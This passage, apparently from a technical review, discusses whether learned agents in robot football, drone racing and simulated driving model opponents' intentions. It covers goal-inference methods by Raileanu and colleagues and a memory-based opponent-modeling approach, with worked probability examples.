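Haarnoja and colleagues set up short football scenes with an opponent that never moved. In ten simulated trials, the opponent started with the ball. Each time, the robot walked to the line between the ball and its own goal, then turned towards the ball. In ten control trials with the opponent away from the ball, it went straight to the ball.

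On the real pitch, the team placed the opponent halfway between the robot and the ball. The robot walked around the opponent in 10 of 10 trials and scored in 9. In 14 control trials with the opponent off to one side, the robot took the direct path and scored in 13. The controls show that the robot was responding to where the opponent stood.

The robot could walk round an opponent without predicting its behaviour, since a post in the same place would call for the same path. The blocking is more informative, because the robot guarded against a shot from an opponent that stood still throughout. This suggests that it still expected shots after training against copies of itself that did shoot. It could not have learned during the trial that this opponent was harmless, because its network receives no record of the opponent's earlier behaviour. Haarnoja and colleagues note that such a record could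 help the robot adapt to opponents in subtler ways.

The evidence from drone racing comes from the critic, a second network that estimates future reward during training. Geles and colleagues took four moments from a real overtake, kept the rivals where they were, and mapped the critic's estimates for other positions of their own drone. The estimates are low near the rivals and also ahead of them, along their likely paths. The critic's estimates therefore depend on where a rival is going. But the critic does not fly the drone, so the map is only indirect evidence about how the policy chooses its path.

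Cusumano-Towner and colleagues made similar maps for driving. A stationary car is in danger when it is in front of a vehicle moving at 36 kilometres per hour. As the car speeds up, the danger zone moves behind the other vehicle, where the car would run into it.

They also removed road users from a scene one at a time and measured how much the policy's choice of action and the critic's estimate changed. The two networks sometimes responded to different road users. A speeding car approaching a queue at a red light lowered the critic's estimate but did not necessarily change the policy's action if the driver could do nothing about it. An obstruction 150 metres down the road could affect the networks' outputs even when a parked car a few metres away did not, so the networks evidently respond to what matters for the drive rather than simply to what is closest.

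In another test, a scripted car either kept a steady speed or did something unexpected. When the car cut in, the policy changed lanes, and when the car stopped in the road, the policy drove past it. The policy responded suitably to what the other car was doing, but it may not have predicted the change before it began.

### A forecast or an intention?

Whether an agent models an opponent's intentions is hard to tell from outside, because a good forecast of motion can lead to the same behaviour. Let $m$ be what the agent can observe of an opponent at this moment, $g$ the opponent's goal and $a$ its next action. Then

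$$P(a\mid m)=\sum_g P(g\mid m)\,P(a\mid m,g).$$

A network can learn the left side from experience without representing any goals. For example, it would learn that cars slowing down in a left-turn lane usually turn left. An agent that models intentions estimates $g$ and updates the estimate as the opponent acts. It can therefore expect different behavior from two opponents who currently look identical.

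Gigaflow's policy has no memory, so it can't use what a driver did earlier to predict what that driver will do next. Suppose half of all drivers are careful and give way 95 per cent of the time, and the other half are reckless and give way 40 per cent of the time. Without further information, the chance that a driver gives way is 67.5 per cent. Now suppose a driver ran a red light a minute ago, which reckless drivers do 60 per cent of the time and careful ones 5 per cent. Someone who remembers this should be about 92 per cent sure that the driver is reckless, and put the chance of giving way at about 44 per cent. Gigaflow's traffic contains drivers who differ in roughly this way, but its policy has to treat both kinds alike once the violation is over.

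By this standard, the probes show forecasts of motion and learned expectations, but not a model of a particular opponent's intentions. A rival's position and velocity are enough to explain why the drone's map has low values ahead of that rival. A rival flying at 15 metres per second will be 3 metres further on in 0.2 seconds, whatever its pilot intends.

The drone policy could do more, because it has a memory. Geles and colleagues write that the memory lets it maintain beliefs about opponents' intentions, but they report no test of what the memory contains. They could test it by simulating two rivals that arrive at the same place with the same velocity, one after blocking every attempt to pass and the other after giving way. If the drone then tried to pass only the rival that had given way, it would be using what it had learned about each rival.

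### Using oneself as the model

Some researchers have built a model of the opponent's goal into the agent. Raileanu, Denton and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, had each agent ask, in effect, what goal it would have had if it had acted as the other player did. The agent's network takes in the situation, its own goal and a guess at the other's goal, and gives a probability for each action. To improve the guess, the agent runs the same network from the other player's position and looks for the goal that best explains the moves so far:

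$$\hat g=\arg\max_g\sum_t\log\pi(a_t^{\text{other}}\mid s_t^{\text{other}},g,g_{\text{self}}).$$

Suppose the agent would step left 70 per cent of the time if it wanted orange coins, 20 per cent if it wanted blue and 10 per cent if it wanted red. If the other player steps left twice in similar situations, the odds that it wants orange, blue or red are 0.49 to 0.04 to 0.01, so the probability that it wants orange is about 91 per cent.

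The team tested this in small grid games. In one, two partners each have a secret favourite colour and collect coins for a shared reward. The reward is the square of the number of coins in one favourite colour, plus the square of the number in the other, minus the square of the number in the third colour. Four coins in each favourite colour earn 32 points, while four in one favourite colour and four in the third earn nothing, so an agent needs to know its partner's favourite colour.

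In this game, agents that inferred their partner's goal scored higher than agents that only learned to predict their partner's next move. The predictors were moderately accurate, guessing right about half the time, but they picked up as many coins of the harmful colour as of their partner's colour.

In one game, two players competed for some of the same scarce items. An agent that inferred the other player's goal won about 75 to 80 per cent of games against agents that did not, but lost clearly to one that was told the goal. Across the three games in the study, it settled on the right goal before the end in about 60 to 80 per cent of episodes.

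These players all knew the same short list of goals and had learned to pursue them in similar ways. If the other player pursues its goals differently, the agent can become more confident in a wrong guess about them with every move. For example, if a player wants orange coins but approaches them the way the agent would approach blue ones, each step looks like more evidence that the player wants blue.

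The agent also can't recognize a behaviour in another player until it has learned that behaviour itself. In the third game, one player had to hold a door open while the other went through. The method worked only once each agent had learned both roles, and its advantage was smaller than in the other games. Raileanu and colleagues leave to future work opponents that are unlike the agent and opponents it first meets after training. KataGo had this problem with the ring attack, which self-play gave it no incentive to use.

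### Adjusting to an unfamiliar opponent

An agent can instead learn about opponents by playing many different ones. In *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Odrowaz-Sypniewski, Bayrooti and colleagues (2026) object that a fixed list of goals is unavailable in most settings. They also argue that what an agent should predict depends on the game. In rock-paper-scissors, only the opponent's next move matters, while a chess player has to think about positions further ahead.

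The agent has four memory networks, which learn to predict the opponent's next action, the opponent's observations, the future state of the game and the agent's own future reward. Another part of the agent learns how to combine them. During play, the agent uses only its own observations and actions. In Kuhn poker, where the opponent's card is hidden, the agent relied most on the networks for the opponent's observations and for future states. In two of the other three games, the network for its own future reward mattered most.

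The team then trained a simple classifier to identify the agent's opponent from the agent's memory. The classifier did well above chance in all three games they tested, and better than one using an untrained network's memory. In poker the untrained memory was almost useless, so nearly all the information about the opponent came from what the agent had learned to look for. This is direct evidence that an agent can tell opponents apart while it plays, which the football, drone and driving probes don't provide.

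However, the classifier was identifying opponents from the training set. In the three games where the team also tested new opponents, all the methods generally did worse against them, though this one usually matched or beat the others. An agent may treat a new opponent as the most similar one it knows, which works only if the two are alike in the moves that matter. The team deliberately made the opponents diverse in two of the games, but all the games were simulated and each opponent kept to one strategy. An opponent that changes its strategy to exploit the agent would be a harder test.

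An agent could also track how well it predicts its opponent, much as RoboAda does for a robot's body. If the predictions start to fail, the agent could stop relying on its model of the opponent and play a strategy that is safe against anyone. In poker, that strategy can be an approximate equilibrium, but in driving or team games the agent would need some other cautious behaviour, such as leaving more room.
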